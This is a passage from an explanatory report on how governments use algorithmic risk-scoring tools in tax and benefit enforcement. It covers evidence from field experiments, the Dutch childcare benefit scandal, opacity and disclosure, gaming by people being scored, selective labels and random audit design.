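Barwahwala and colleagues give two explanations, selection bias and friction in fitting the model into the tax department's existing systems. A model that learns from the firms officials have already caught may mostly find firms they would have caught anyway. And a visit to an empty address does not bring in any money unless someone then cancels the registration, traces the businesses that used the receipts and makes them pay. The lack of a statistically significant result does not rule out a small benefit, but it falls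 well short of what the model's accuracy suggested.

### Where the algorithm won

The field experiment that most clearly favors algorithms also comes from Senegal. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied a property tax census of over 41,600 properties in 94 neighborhoods of Dakar, the capital. The tax depends on what a property could earn in rent, but the government had almost no reliable rent records. In half of the neighborhoods, chosen at random, officials used their judgment to value each property. In the other half, an algorithm valued properties using satellite images and details that officials recorded on site. The researchers also tested a version that used only location and built area, with no input from officials.

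The researchers paid certified assessors to value 2,289 of the properties as a benchmark. The first algorithm reduced the average gap between the official value and the assessors' value by 45%, and the version without officials by 56%. The second did better partly because officials had entered wrong details about the properties.

Officials had undervalued expensive properties most. Under the tax code, owners of the most valuable fifth of properties should have paid 8.6% of the rental value and owners of the least valuable fifth 4.4%. With officials' valuations, the rates were 1.7% and 3.8%, so the tax fell more heavily on cheaper properties. The version without officials raised the rate for the most valuable fifth to 6.6%.

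The evidence suggested that officials misvalued properties because they lacked knowledge, not because they were corrupt. They made the same mistakes when they valued properties from photographs and had nothing to gain. They also valued the same property 31% lower when told that its owner was retired. The researchers concluded that more training, more experience or more careful hiring would not have helped much.

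Some caution is necessary, because the algorithms were both trained on and judged against assessors' valuations. But they still outperformed the officials on properties excluded from the training, and when the researchers rebuilt them with values from their own surveys.

Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the difference from the audit experiment to the information available. The audit formula was compared with highly skilled tax officials, and its designers had to choose the weights by judgment because they could not observe how much firms had evaded. For property, the researchers could pay for reliable valuations of a sample and fit the algorithm to those.

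### Imperfect compared with whom?

In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, the legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that critics often hold government algorithms to the wrong standard, and that the question is whether an algorithm works better than the human process it would replace. People get tired, forget things and have prejudices, and groups of officials can talk themselves into bad decisions. Nobody can directly observe how an official reached a decision, either. An agency that rejects a tool because it makes mistakes may therefore keep a process that makes more of them. Coglianese and Lai do not think algorithms always work better, and they want agencies to decide case by case, after checking that the task suits machine learning and that the tool would clearly improve on current practice.

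The property tax experiment strongly supports comparing algorithms with existing practice. The algorithm produced a tax of 6.6% where it should have been 8.6%, but rejecting it for that error would have left the owners of Dakar's most valuable homes paying 1.7%. The audit experiment also supports making this comparison, but its result went against the algorithm. Someone who believed only that people are biased, or that computers are consistent, would not have predicted both results.

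In the Indian trial, the model identified bogus firms well, but the tax department gained little because prediction is only one step in enforcement. It is therefore more useful to compare the whole process with and without the tool, including what officials do with the firms it flags, than to compare a person's predictions with a machine's. Karanicolas recommends that agencies critically assess where a tool is likely to work, instead of assuming that technology will improve operations, and be willing to retire systems that fail to do so.

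Agencies also have to decide what counts as an improvement. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) use Pakistani tax returns to estimate each possible audit's immediate revenue, effect on later tax payments and cost. An inspector who appears to do worse than an algorithm on immediate revenue might do better once later payments and costs are included, or the reverse.

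Finally, an average may not show who bears the mistakes. In Dakar, officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, especially when they had met the owner or the property was rented. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that if the government wants to avoid overcharging their owners, it could leave the cheapest fifth of properties to officials and use the algorithm alone for the rest.

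## Who cannot see how the tools work, and why

A tool is opaque to a person or body that cannot learn how it reaches its results. The same fraud model can be opaque to a claimant, partly clear to the official handling the claim and familiar to the analyst who built it.

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep its method secret. The method may be open to inspection, but only people with technical training can understand it. Or a machine learning model may be so complex that even specialists can't follow how it turns its inputs into a particular result.

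A remedy for one source of opacity may do nothing for the others. Publishing a model's code ends the secrecy but doesn't help a claimant who can't read code. An expert who reads every tree in a random forest may still be unable to briefly explain why it gave one company a high score. Robodebt had neither problem, since anyone given a clear explanation of the averaging could have checked the arithmetic.

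Complexity is probably the excuse for opacity that holds up least often. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that people often overstate it. Even if nobody fully understands a model, an agency can disclose what data it learned from, what it predicts and how often it is wrong. Engstrom and colleagues write that a tool may make enforcement easier to examine, because an agency has to state its priorities explicitly to build one, whereas the judgments of hundreds of inspectors may never be written down.

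### The person who is flagged

People often don't know that a tool selected their case. An agency can tell someone that it is reviewing their claim without mentioning that a tool scored it. The human rights organization Amnesty International has documented harm from risk profiling in nine countries, including Denmark, France and Sweden. According to Amnesty's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a widespread lack of transparency leaves people unable to challenge these systems or defend their rights. Amnesty is not neutral, since it wants governments to ban risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security, but its point about transparency doesn't depend on accepting a ban.

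How much it matters that an agency doesn't explain why a tool flagged someone depends on what the agency does next. A taxpayer whose score only leads to an audit can defend a deduction with receipts without knowing the score, but someone whose income the agency stops as soon as the tool selects them needs to know why right away.

An explanation of one case also can't show whether an agency makes more mistakes with one group than another. Suppose it wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants in one group and 2% in another. Every claimant receives the same letter, and none of them can tell from it that one group faces twice the risk. People can find the difference only if someone publishes or investigates the totals for each group.

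### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

Caseworkers can know almost as little about how the tools work as the people they investigate. The best-known example is the Dutch childcare benefit affair, in which the tax authorities wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud.

The Dutch government reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare, from about a third for high earners to 96% for people with low incomes. It pays in advance, calculates the final entitlement later and reclaims any excess. A mistaken finding that a family was not entitled to the benefit therefore costs the poorest families the most. A low-income family that spends €10,000 a year on childcare receives €9,600. If the authorities decide after five years that it was never entitled to the benefit, they can demand €48,000.

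From 2011 the Dutch government adopted harsher and more automated measures against benefit fraud. In 2013 the tax authorities introduced a "risk classification model", which scored applications and renewals by their risk of being inaccurate. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and non-citizens received higher scores. This account comes mainly from Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on reports by the Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary committee.

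Payments stopped as soon as the model selected someone, and a civil servant then had to review the case by hand. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) explains that the civil servant was not told why the model had given a high score. The parents received no meaningful explanation either.

This made the review a weak safeguard. An official who saw only a high score could not tell whether "not a Dutch citizen" was among the reasons for it, and so could not object that nationality is no evidence of fraud. The official might reasonably have assumed that the score had a sound basis, and searched the file until a missing signature or a late payment seemed to confirm it.

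The model could also change its behavior as it learned from experience, without a programmer writing the change. Amnesty International says this created a discriminatory loop. Such a loop can arise when a model learns from an agency's past choices about whom to investigate.

The tax authorities also had a financial incentive to take money from parents whether or not the parents had done anything wrong. To show that their new methods worked, they had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the costs. Some parents had made only small administrative errors, and others had made none.

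The demands pushed families into debt, and some lost their homes because they could not pay the rent or mortgage. Parents also reported unemployment, mental health problems and divorce. Eychenne, in *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*, estimates that 25,000 to 35,000 families may have been victims since 2012. The article describes a single mother of two who faced a demand for about €70,000 without knowing where the debt came from. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It announced a fixed payment for victims that month, but Amnesty International criticized the plan for including no compensation specifically for discrimination.

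Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the affair, which also involved rigid readings of the law, ruthless debt collection and officials who ignored warnings from whistleblowers and the national ombudsman. Better explanations might have revealed the use of nationality much earlier to the people best placed to notice it, but they would not have fixed the harsh rules.

### Do officials trust the score too much?

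Agencies often answer criticism of a tool by saying that a person makes the final decision, but that person is a safeguard only if they can recognize when the tool is wrong. Officials might defer to a score even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Or they might follow the score only when it fits what they already believe about a group of people.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for both problems in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm, while others received an equivalent one from a human expert.

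| Experiment | Participants | More deference to the algorithm than to the expert? | More likely to follow advice that fit a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | No | Not tested |
| Second | 904 | No | Yes, from either source |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

The third experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefit scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination, which would explain why the stereotype effect disappeared. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The results also don't show that people treat algorithms with enough suspicion, because participants may have trusted the human expert too much as well.

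*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) offers somewhat reassuring evidence from a real workplace, a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Workers can look up hundreds of pieces of information about a family, more than they can use systematically, so the county introduced a tool that condenses the records into one risk score. County guidelines strongly encouraged workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

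Some of the scores that workers saw were wrong, so the researchers could compare how workers responded to correct and incorrect scores. Workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

Unlike the Dutch officials, the call workers knew what the caller had reported and could look at the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting a score. Michigan's unemployment staff often started from the same misleading wage averages as the computer. Human review seems to work better when the reviewer has good independent evidence, though these agencies differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

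Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that fraud examiners may rely too heavily on a risk score or be drawn to familiar kinds of fraud, and that agencies should test how staff use a tool as well as whether the model is accurate. The paper does not test this argument experimentally, but even an accurate model can lead to bad decisions if examiners treat every high score as proof of fraud.

Sometimes it is better not to show officials the score. The UK's benefits department, DWP, has sent caseworkers a random sample of claims that its model did not rate as high-risk, without telling them which claims these were. A caseworker who doesn't know which claims the model flagged can't simply follow it, so the comparison between flagged and unflagged claims is fairer. The Dutch officials were in the worst position, since they knew that the model had flagged someone as suspicious but not why.

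### Why SEC investigators wanted reasons

According to Engstrom and colleagues, technologists at the SEC found that enforcement staff were often unmoved when a model simply labeled an investment adviser "high risk". The label might be based on dozens of pages of disclosures, and staff wanted to know which part had triggered it and why.

This demand was partly practical. If an investigator learns that an unusual description of fees raised the score, they can check the fees. Otherwise they have to read the whole filing again, and the tool has saved them little time.

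The SEC's staff could insist on reasons because they were free to ignore the tool. To persuade them to use it, the technologists looked for ways to identify which features had driven a result. Engstrom and colleagues call this a kind of "internal" due process, in which pressure from colleagues, rather than from judges, makes a tool more accountable. The Dutch officials could not ignore their model, because they had to review the cases it sent them.

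An explanation of a score can still mislead. A list of the most important features shows what most affected the score, which may differ from what the adviser did wrong. If the word "offshore" raised a score because many past violators used it, the explanation is accurate, but an adviser who used the word to describe a lawful offshore fund did nothing wrong by using it.

### What outsiders can find out

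Journalists and researchers usually depend on what an agency publishes or what they can obtain under freedom-of-information laws. These laws exempt information whose release would make law enforcement harder, and agencies can apply the exemptions broadly.

*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 requests to DWP since 2018 about its automated tools for detecting benefit fraud and error. The department fully answered seven and partly answered 24. For most of the refusals and partial refusals, it cited the law enforcement exemption, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to get around the checks.

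DWP also withheld its tools' error rates in response to some of the earlier requests. But it has published the precision and recall of its model for finding urgent messages from claimants, so it is able to report such figures. It was presumably willing to publish these because no one is worried that fraudsters will game the message model.

Whether people got documents from DWP depended as much on persistence as on what they asked for. In four cases, DWP released documents only after someone complained to the Information Commissioner, who regulates information rights. Others who asked for the same documents but did not complain got nothing. Even after a complaint, DWP redacted parts of its record of the benefit advances model. But if a redacted document is safe to release to someone who complains, it was probably safe to release to the person who asked first.

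Currie and Spring looked only at requests made through one public website, so their figures may not represent all requests to DWP. In the early years, people who asked for a named document did better than those who asked general questions about AI. Outsiders therefore need to know that a document exists before they can ask for it effectively.

Outside review in Denmark has been similarly limited. According to Fortune (2024), Amnesty examined four of the 60 algorithms that the Danish benefits agency used to detect fraud, and had to work with redacted data. That is enough to raise concerns about those four, but it provides little evidence about the other 56.

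### Trade secrets

Agencies and their suppliers also refuse to disclose how a tool works because competitors could copy it. For example, Engstrom and colleagues could not determine the design of the facial recognition system at US Customs and Border Protection because the private vendors closely guard their intellectual property.

The main economic argument for trade secrecy is that a company won't spend money on inventing something if rivals can take it for free. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this argument often doesn't apply to government tools:

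- If the agency built the tool itself, the public has already paid for it, and the agency has no competitors.
- If a company built the tool to order, the parties could have included the cost of the invention in the price.
- If the agency bought a standard product that the company also sells to others, disclosure could do the company real harm.

Suppose a vendor spends $2 million on a fraud model and plans to make a profit by selling it to 20 states for $150,000 each. If the first state publishes the full code, a rival could offer the same model for much less. But if a state pays $2.5 million for a model of its own, the vendor has made its profit before anyone else sees the code. A state could also require disclosure in the contract from the start, though the vendor might charge more.

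DWP cited a commercial exemption as well as the law enforcement exemption when it refused some requests about the advances model, even though its own staff had developed the model. Some of the withheld material may have concerned suppliers' software or data, but the usual case for trade secrecy is weak for a model that the department built and does not sell.

Even where a company has a good claim to trade secrecy, the protection may last too long. Trade secret law normally lets competitors take a product apart and work out how it was made. Cofone and Strandburg note that this may be nearly impossible with a scoring system that a single agency runs in private. Such a system could stay secret indefinitely, both from competitors and from the people it scores.

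### What vendors tell public buyers

An agency that buys a tool needs to know more about it than the public does. In the US, a coalition of state and local governments has tried to get this information with an "AI FactSheet", a form with 23 open-ended questions about a product, including its design, training data and performance. More than 300 public bodies use the form.

For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who write, review or use them. Two researchers scored each form on several subjects, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), and settled disagreements by discussion.

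Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor said only that it had used "tens of thousands of images", so a city couldn't tell from this what the images showed or where they came from.

Vendors documented performance just as poorly. On 21 forms, they reported no results, although 18 of those forms mentioned a way of measuring performance. Some other vendors gave a number without enough information to interpret it, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. In the earlier example of 5,000 benefit reviews, a tool that flagged nobody would have been 98% accurate. No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer could not easily compare two products.

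The interviews help explain why. Many vendors saw the form as marketing, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. The coalition publishes forms in a searchable registry, where they may be the first thing a potential customer reads. Vendors also worried about giving information to competitors and about legal risk. Agencies wanted evidence that a product was good enough to buy, but often lacked the expertise to interpret a detailed answer. One public official said they didn't care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

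A public, voluntary form is a poor way to learn about a product's weaknesses, because a vendor that admits to a 15% error rate could lose business to one that claims "high accuracy" and gives no figure. An agency could reduce this problem by requiring every bidder to run its product on the same test cases and report the results privately.

Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are still useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor says that human review prevents bias, a city can ask who does the review and what they check. Vendors may also disclose more later, under a confidentiality agreement, than they do on the forms. Many of the products were chatbots, permit tools and similar software for local governments, so the findings don't show how much the suppliers of federal fraud models tell their customers.

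Other evidence suggests that agencies often fail to get basic facts about the tools they buy. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study by Brauneis and Goodman of public records requests to 42 US agencies. The agencies consistently lacked basic information, such as what data the developers had used to train the tools or which inputs affected a decision. An agency in this position can't answer a records request properly even if it wants to. Engstrom and colleagues describe a federal border control agency that relied on contractors and could not explain the failure rates of one of its biometric scanning tools.

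### What the IRS did not know about its own AI

Even a large agency with its own data scientists can lose track of its tools. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) examined the IRS's internal inventory of AI uses, which listed 126 active uses as of June 2025, up from 10 in 2022. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from public reporting. Even a complete and up-to-date public list would therefore have shown at most 61, less than half.

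The inventory was also of little help to the IRS itself. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit to the agency, which makes it hard to say later that those tools have failed. Nearly 10% lacked key information about their status, such as whether the tool was still in development. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries.

The IRS's AI inventory left out some tools altogether. It did not list the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including its biometric technology. Officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. The inventory also omitted several tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information for their cases. The officials responsible for the missing tools knew that the IRS had rules for AI but did not know that the rules covered contractors' tools.

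In the ID.me case, the IRS had not kept track of what it was buying. None of Burrell's three sources of opacity quite fits this case, because the problem was not that the technology was too complicated for IRS officials, and GAO doesn't say that the company hid it. Procurement officials explained that contracts tend to describe the result an agency wants rather than the technology the supplier will use. About 80% of the AI uses in the inventory involved some contracting, and as of May 2025 the procurement office had not searched its existing contracts for other AI uses.

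A listed tool can also have more uses than its entry shows. The IRS originally developed one tool to help choose tax returns for research audits, but two other parts of the agency had since begun using it to choose audits based on risk. The inventory covered all three uses in one entry. IRS officials thought this was reasonable because the goals were similar, while GAO wanted separate entries. GAO has the better argument, because a tool that works well for one group of taxpayers may work badly for another, and a single entry makes that difference easy to overlook.

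Staff cuts made the problem worse. The team responsible for AI governance lost more than three quarters of its staff in 2025. It suspended its quality reviews and accepted incomplete inventory entries because it preferred partial information about a tool to none. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, and in February 2026 it published a policy that covers contractors and law enforcement more clearly. The inventory may therefore have improved since GAO examined it.

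### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The best argument for secrecy is that violators will use any information about a tool to avoid it. The SEC, for example, has a model that looks for warning signs in the wording of investment advisers' filings. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an adviser who knew how it worked could add or remove key language to avoid being flagged. Changing a few sentences takes almost no effort and doesn't make the adviser any more honest.

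This argument works only under certain conditions. According to Cofone and Strandburg, a disclosure seriously increases the risk of harmful gaming only if four things are true:

1. The tool relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the agency really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change in order to get a better result.
3. The change is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves how they look to the tool without improving their actual behavior.

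The last condition is easy to overlook. If a business starts declaring its sales correctly after learning that the tax agency checks them against customs records, the agency has achieved its goal without an audit.

A Dutch model for checking student grants shows how much the features of a single tool can differ. As *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) explains, the model calculated a risk score as

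risk score = education factor × (distance-and-age factor + age factor).

The distance was measured between the student's home and their parents' home, which mattered because students who live away from home can get a larger grant. The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational education and 1.0 for higher professional education. A score of 80 or more meant "very high risk".

Suppose the two factors in parentheses add up to 70 for a student at the lowest vocational level. The score is 1.2 × 70 = 84, which puts the student in the highest category. The student can't change their age, and it would be absurd to switch to another type of education just to avoid a check. But a student who actually lives with their parents could register at a friend's address farther away. If that lowered the sum from 70 to 65, the score would fall to 78, just below the cut-off.

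The government could therefore disclose that it uses age and education without helping anyone cheat. The public could then ask whether students in vocational education should face more checks. Publishing the exact points for each distance is riskier, because a dishonest student could use them to work out how far away the friend needs to live.

Whether it is worth faking something depends on the cost. Someone who cares only about money will do it if

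cost of faking < reduction in the chance of being caught × loss if caught.

If faking a feature lowers a person's chance of being caught from 6% to 1%, and being caught would cost them $20,000, then faking it is worth up to $1,000 to them. For a company with $5 million at stake, the same reduction is worth $250,000, which could pay for experts to work out how a secret model behaves. Engstrom and colleagues worry that the SEC's model may fall more heavily on small firms, which can't afford the computer scientists who would help a large firm avoid it. Secrecy still makes gaming more expensive, but it offers the least protection against companies with the most money at stake.

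Publishing an exact cut-off is usually more dangerous than publishing the general method. Suppose a company has sales of $1 million and a true profit of $120,000, but declares only $20,000, or 2% of sales. If the tax agency says it looks for unusually low profit margins, the company knows it is at risk but not how much more it needs to declare. If the agency says it audits companies with margins below 5%, the company can declare $51,000 and still hide $69,000. At a tax rate of 25%, it would pay $12,750 instead of the $30,000 it owes.

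Cofone and Strandburg argue that agencies can disclose error rates, and how errors and outcomes vary between groups, without raising concerns about gaming or trade secrets. If an agency announces that 30% of the people it flags have done something wrong, violators learn nothing about how to avoid being flagged. A very detailed breakdown might be an exception. If an agency reported that it caught only 1% of one particular kind of false invoice, some people would switch to that kind. The agency could avoid this by publishing broader categories.

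The defense of secrecy therefore holds for the exact weights and cut-offs of features that people can easily fake, while the agency still uses them. It doesn't justify hiding those details from courts or independent auditors, who have no reason to cheat the tool.

| Information | Could it help a violator? | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| That the agency uses a tool, and for what | Rarely | The public |
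| Overall error rates and differences between groups | Rarely | The public |
| Features that people can't change | No | The public |
| Exact weights and cut-offs for features that are easy to fake | Yes | Auditors and courts, in confidence |

Keeping the details from the public also doesn't stop people inside the system from gaming it. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) cites earlier research on caseworkers who adjusted an algorithm's scores so that foster parents would receive more money. Good foster homes were scarce, and the caseworkers wanted foster parents to keep the children. Anyone who later relied on those scores would have been misled about the children's needs.

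Agencies have reason to exaggerate the risk of gaming, because secrecy can hide a bad tool as well as hinder violators. Cofone and Strandburg therefore don't want agencies to decide for themselves what to disclose. They would start with error rates, which are safe to publish. If the rates differed greatly between groups, or if one type of error were far more common than the other, the agency would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. A fraud model might produce many false positives for an innocent reason, such as a low base rate of fraud, but the agency would have to give that reason rather than just cite the risk of gaming.

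## How to tell whether a tool finds real violations

An agency may be unable to publish a tool's error rates because it normally learns the truth only about the cases it checks. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized it in machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. If doctors order a biopsy only when a scan looks suspicious, they never learn how many tumors the scans missed.

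In the earlier example of 100,000 benefit claims, staff reviewed the 5,000 that the tool flagged and found 300 wrongful ones. They can calculate the tool's precision, 6%, from these reviews, but not its recall, because they don't know how many of the 95,000 unreviewed claims are wrongful. Recall could be anywhere from 0.3%, if all of them are, to 100%, if none are. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the similar point that analysts can't determine a model's average error, or some disparities between groups, from selected cases without further assumptions.

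Results from selected cases can also hide unfairness. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites research on police stops in New York City. Error rates could be equal across groups among the people police had stopped, while significant differences remained among all residents. The trading records behind the SEC's insider-trading tools are also a selected sample.

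Statisticians can sometimes correct for the selection by giving more weight to checked cases that resemble unchecked ones. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision to check and the result. If an inspector acted on a rumor that never went into the file, the correction will be wrong. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records include all of these factors. For instance, an agency may never check some kinds of case, so there are no results to reweight.

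### How a false pattern sustains itself

Selective labels do more damage when an agency uses them to train its next model. Suppose groups A and B each contain 10,000 people, and 5% of each group have made an error. For historical reasons, the agency checks far more people in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True errors | 500 | 500 |
| People checked | 900 | 100 |
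| Errors found | 45 | 5 |
| Error rate among people checked | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate if unchecked people count as compliant | 0.45% | 0.05% |

If a model is trained on data that counts unchecked people as compliant, it predicts the rates in the last row, so group A looks nine times as risky as group B. If the agency then makes all of its next 1,000 checks in group A, which has the higher predicted risk, it finds about 50 errors there and none in B, which seems to confirm the model. If it instead divides the checks in proportion to the predicted rates, it repeats the 900–100 split every year and never discovers the mistake.

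One fix is to train the model only on people the agency has checked, which gives 5% for both groups. But with only 100 checks in group B, there is about a 12% chance of finding two errors or fewer if the true rate is 5%. An agency that found two might conclude that B was safe and stop checking it, and would then collect no evidence that could correct the mistake.

Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that in a mathematical model of software that tells police where to patrol, the software keeps sending officers to the same neighborhoods whatever the true crime rates are. Crime reports from residents weaken this feedback loop but do not remove it, and tips from the public probably have a similar effect in audits.

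Ensign and colleagues also showed that changing the data fed into the system can stop the loop. In the example above, the agency could give more weight to errors found in the group it checks less often. It checks 9% of group A and 1% of group B, so each error it finds would count as about 11 in group A and 100 in group B. The agency would then estimate 500 errors in each group, provided it chose whom to check within each group at random.

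### What random audits can measure

To estimate what a tool misses, an agency has to check some cases the tool did not flag. Suppose staff draw 1,000 claims at random from the 95,000 unflagged ones and find that 18 are wrongful. That is 1.8%, which implies about 1,710 wrongful claims among all the unflagged ones. Then

recall = 300 / (300 + 1,710) = 15%,

and the base rate is 2,010 out of 100,000, or 2%. These estimates are rough because they depend on only 18 cases. The usual 95% range for the number of missed claims runs from about 1,000 to 2,700, so the recall could be anywhere from 10% to 23%.

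Rare violations need much larger samples. To estimate a base rate *p* to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, an agency needs a random sample of roughly

*n* = 96 × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

| True base rate | Random checks needed | Compliant people checked |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 380 | 300 |
| 5% | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,400 |
| 0.1% | 95,900 | 95,800 |

Almost all the extra work falls on people who did nothing wrong. Finding no violations in a small sample is also weak reassurance, since the true rate could still be about 1% after 300 checks that turn up none.

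US agencies already do some of this work, because federal law requires many of them to estimate their improper payments. Guidance from 2018 set a maximum margin of error of three percentage points, though later guidance gave agencies more discretion. At an improper-payment rate like Medicare's 6.55%, about 260 randomly chosen payments would be enough to achieve that margin if every payment counted equally. But three points would be too wide a margin to be useful for a program in which 1% of payments are wrong, and 260 payments would contain too few errors to measure a tool's recall.

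The best-known random audits are those of the IRS's National Research Program. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program worked when it selected about 15,000 returns a year. The IRS divides taxpayers into groups by income and the credits they claim, samples some groups more heavily than others, and weights the results to represent the whole country. In 2014, the average understatement among the people audited was $5,024, but the weighted average, which estimates the figure for all taxpayers, was $1,218.

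The IRS uses these audits to estimate the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, which it put at $441 billion a year at the time. It also trains its main scoring formula for individual returns on them rather than on its ordinary audits, which keeps the formula out of the feedback loop described above. Researchers outside the agency have used the same audits to study racial disparity.

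Research audits burden the people selected because they go through a return almost line by line, while ordinary audits concentrate on particular issues. Between 2006 and 2014, about half of the audits in the sample ended without a significant change, which amounted to between 6,800 and 8,200 people a year. Critics have objected to this burden, and Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that an audit that finds nothing can make people less compliant later. However, random selection may deter some cheating, since nobody can be certain of escaping an audit. Henderson and colleagues also reported that the program had been shrinking and was under pressure to shrink further.

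Random audits also detect only what auditors can find. If auditors overlook money hidden in a foreign company, a tool that also overlooks it will appear to have higher recall than it does. The IRS adjusts its tax gap estimates for undetected errors, but the adjustments rely on assumptions.

### Looking for revenue and measuring it at the same time

The IRS runs its random audits and its revenue-seeking audits as separate programs. Henderson and colleagues, several of whom worked at the agency, tested whether one program could do both jobs. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, is a lottery with better odds for riskier returns:

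1. A random forest predicts how much understated tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The agency can choose to audit a few returns with the highest predictions automatically.
3. Analysts set how strongly the lottery should favor high predictions. At the lowest setting, every remaining return has nearly the same chance.
4. A computer sorts the returns into bins with similar scores.
5. It draws a bin, with better odds for riskier bins, and then draws a return from that bin at random. It repeats this until the agency has used up its audits.
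6. After the audits, analysts divide each result by the chance that the return had of being selected.

The last step is called Horvitz–Thompson estimation. For a population of *N* returns, the estimated average understatement is

(1/*N*) × Σ (*rᵢ* / *pᵢ*),

where the sum covers the audited returns, *rᵢ* is the amount found on return *i*, and *pᵢ* is its chance of selection. Suppose the agency can audit 100 of 1,000 returns.

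| | 100 high-risk returns | 900 low-risk returns |
|---|---|---|
| Average understatement | $5,000 | $200 |
| Audits | 80 | 20 |
| Chance of selection | 80% | 2.2% |
| Amount found | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| Amount found, divided by the chance of selection | $500,000 | $180,000 |

The audits find $404,000 and correctly estimate the total at $680,000. Random selection would also give a correct estimate on average, but would find only about $68,000. Auditing only the high-risk returns would find $500,000 but provide no information about the other 900.

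The method's weakness is that each low-risk audit stands for 45 returns. If one of those 20 people understated their tax by $10,000, that single audit adds $450,000 to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions, but it can be far off in any one year.

To test the method, Henderson and colleagues treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. They let each method choose 600 audits a year, revealed the results after a one-year delay, and repeated the exercise 20 times on different subsets of the data. In the table, "bias" is how far the estimates were from the truth on average, and "spread" is how much they varied between repetitions, measured by the standard deviation.

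| Method | Understated tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a separate random sample | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
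| Adaptive Bin Sampling, steadier estimate | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The steadier version found more than three times as much money as random selection, and about 90 fewer people a year went through an audit that found little or nothing. But random selection is easy to beat. The separate random sample in the third row is closest to how the IRS organizes its audits. Compared with that, Adaptive Bin Sampling found about as much money and cut the spread by between a sixth and a third, which is a useful but much smaller improvement.

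Auditing only the highest predictions and using the model to guess the rest gave a biased estimate, but in a typical year it was roughly 19% off, compared with 25% for the steadier version of the lottery. The case for the lottery depends on having more data. With 15,000 audits instead of 600, the spread of its estimates should fall to about a fifth, while the bias of the other method might not fall at all. An agency that audited only the highest predictions also could not tell how biased its estimate was. Henderson and colleagues could tell only because they had the random audits for comparison.

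The researchers did not model deterrence, and they counted audits without considering that some cost far more than others. They said the IRS would not use any of these models directly but was drawing on this and related research to improve how it selects audits.

### What the label records

Random selection gives an agency a representative sample of cases, but the agency still has to record correctly whether each one is a violation. Coston and colleagues call a model valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. A model trained to predict "fraud" is valid only if the cases labeled as fraud are fraud. In practice, the label may record a caseworker's suspicion, an unanswered letter or an honest mistake.

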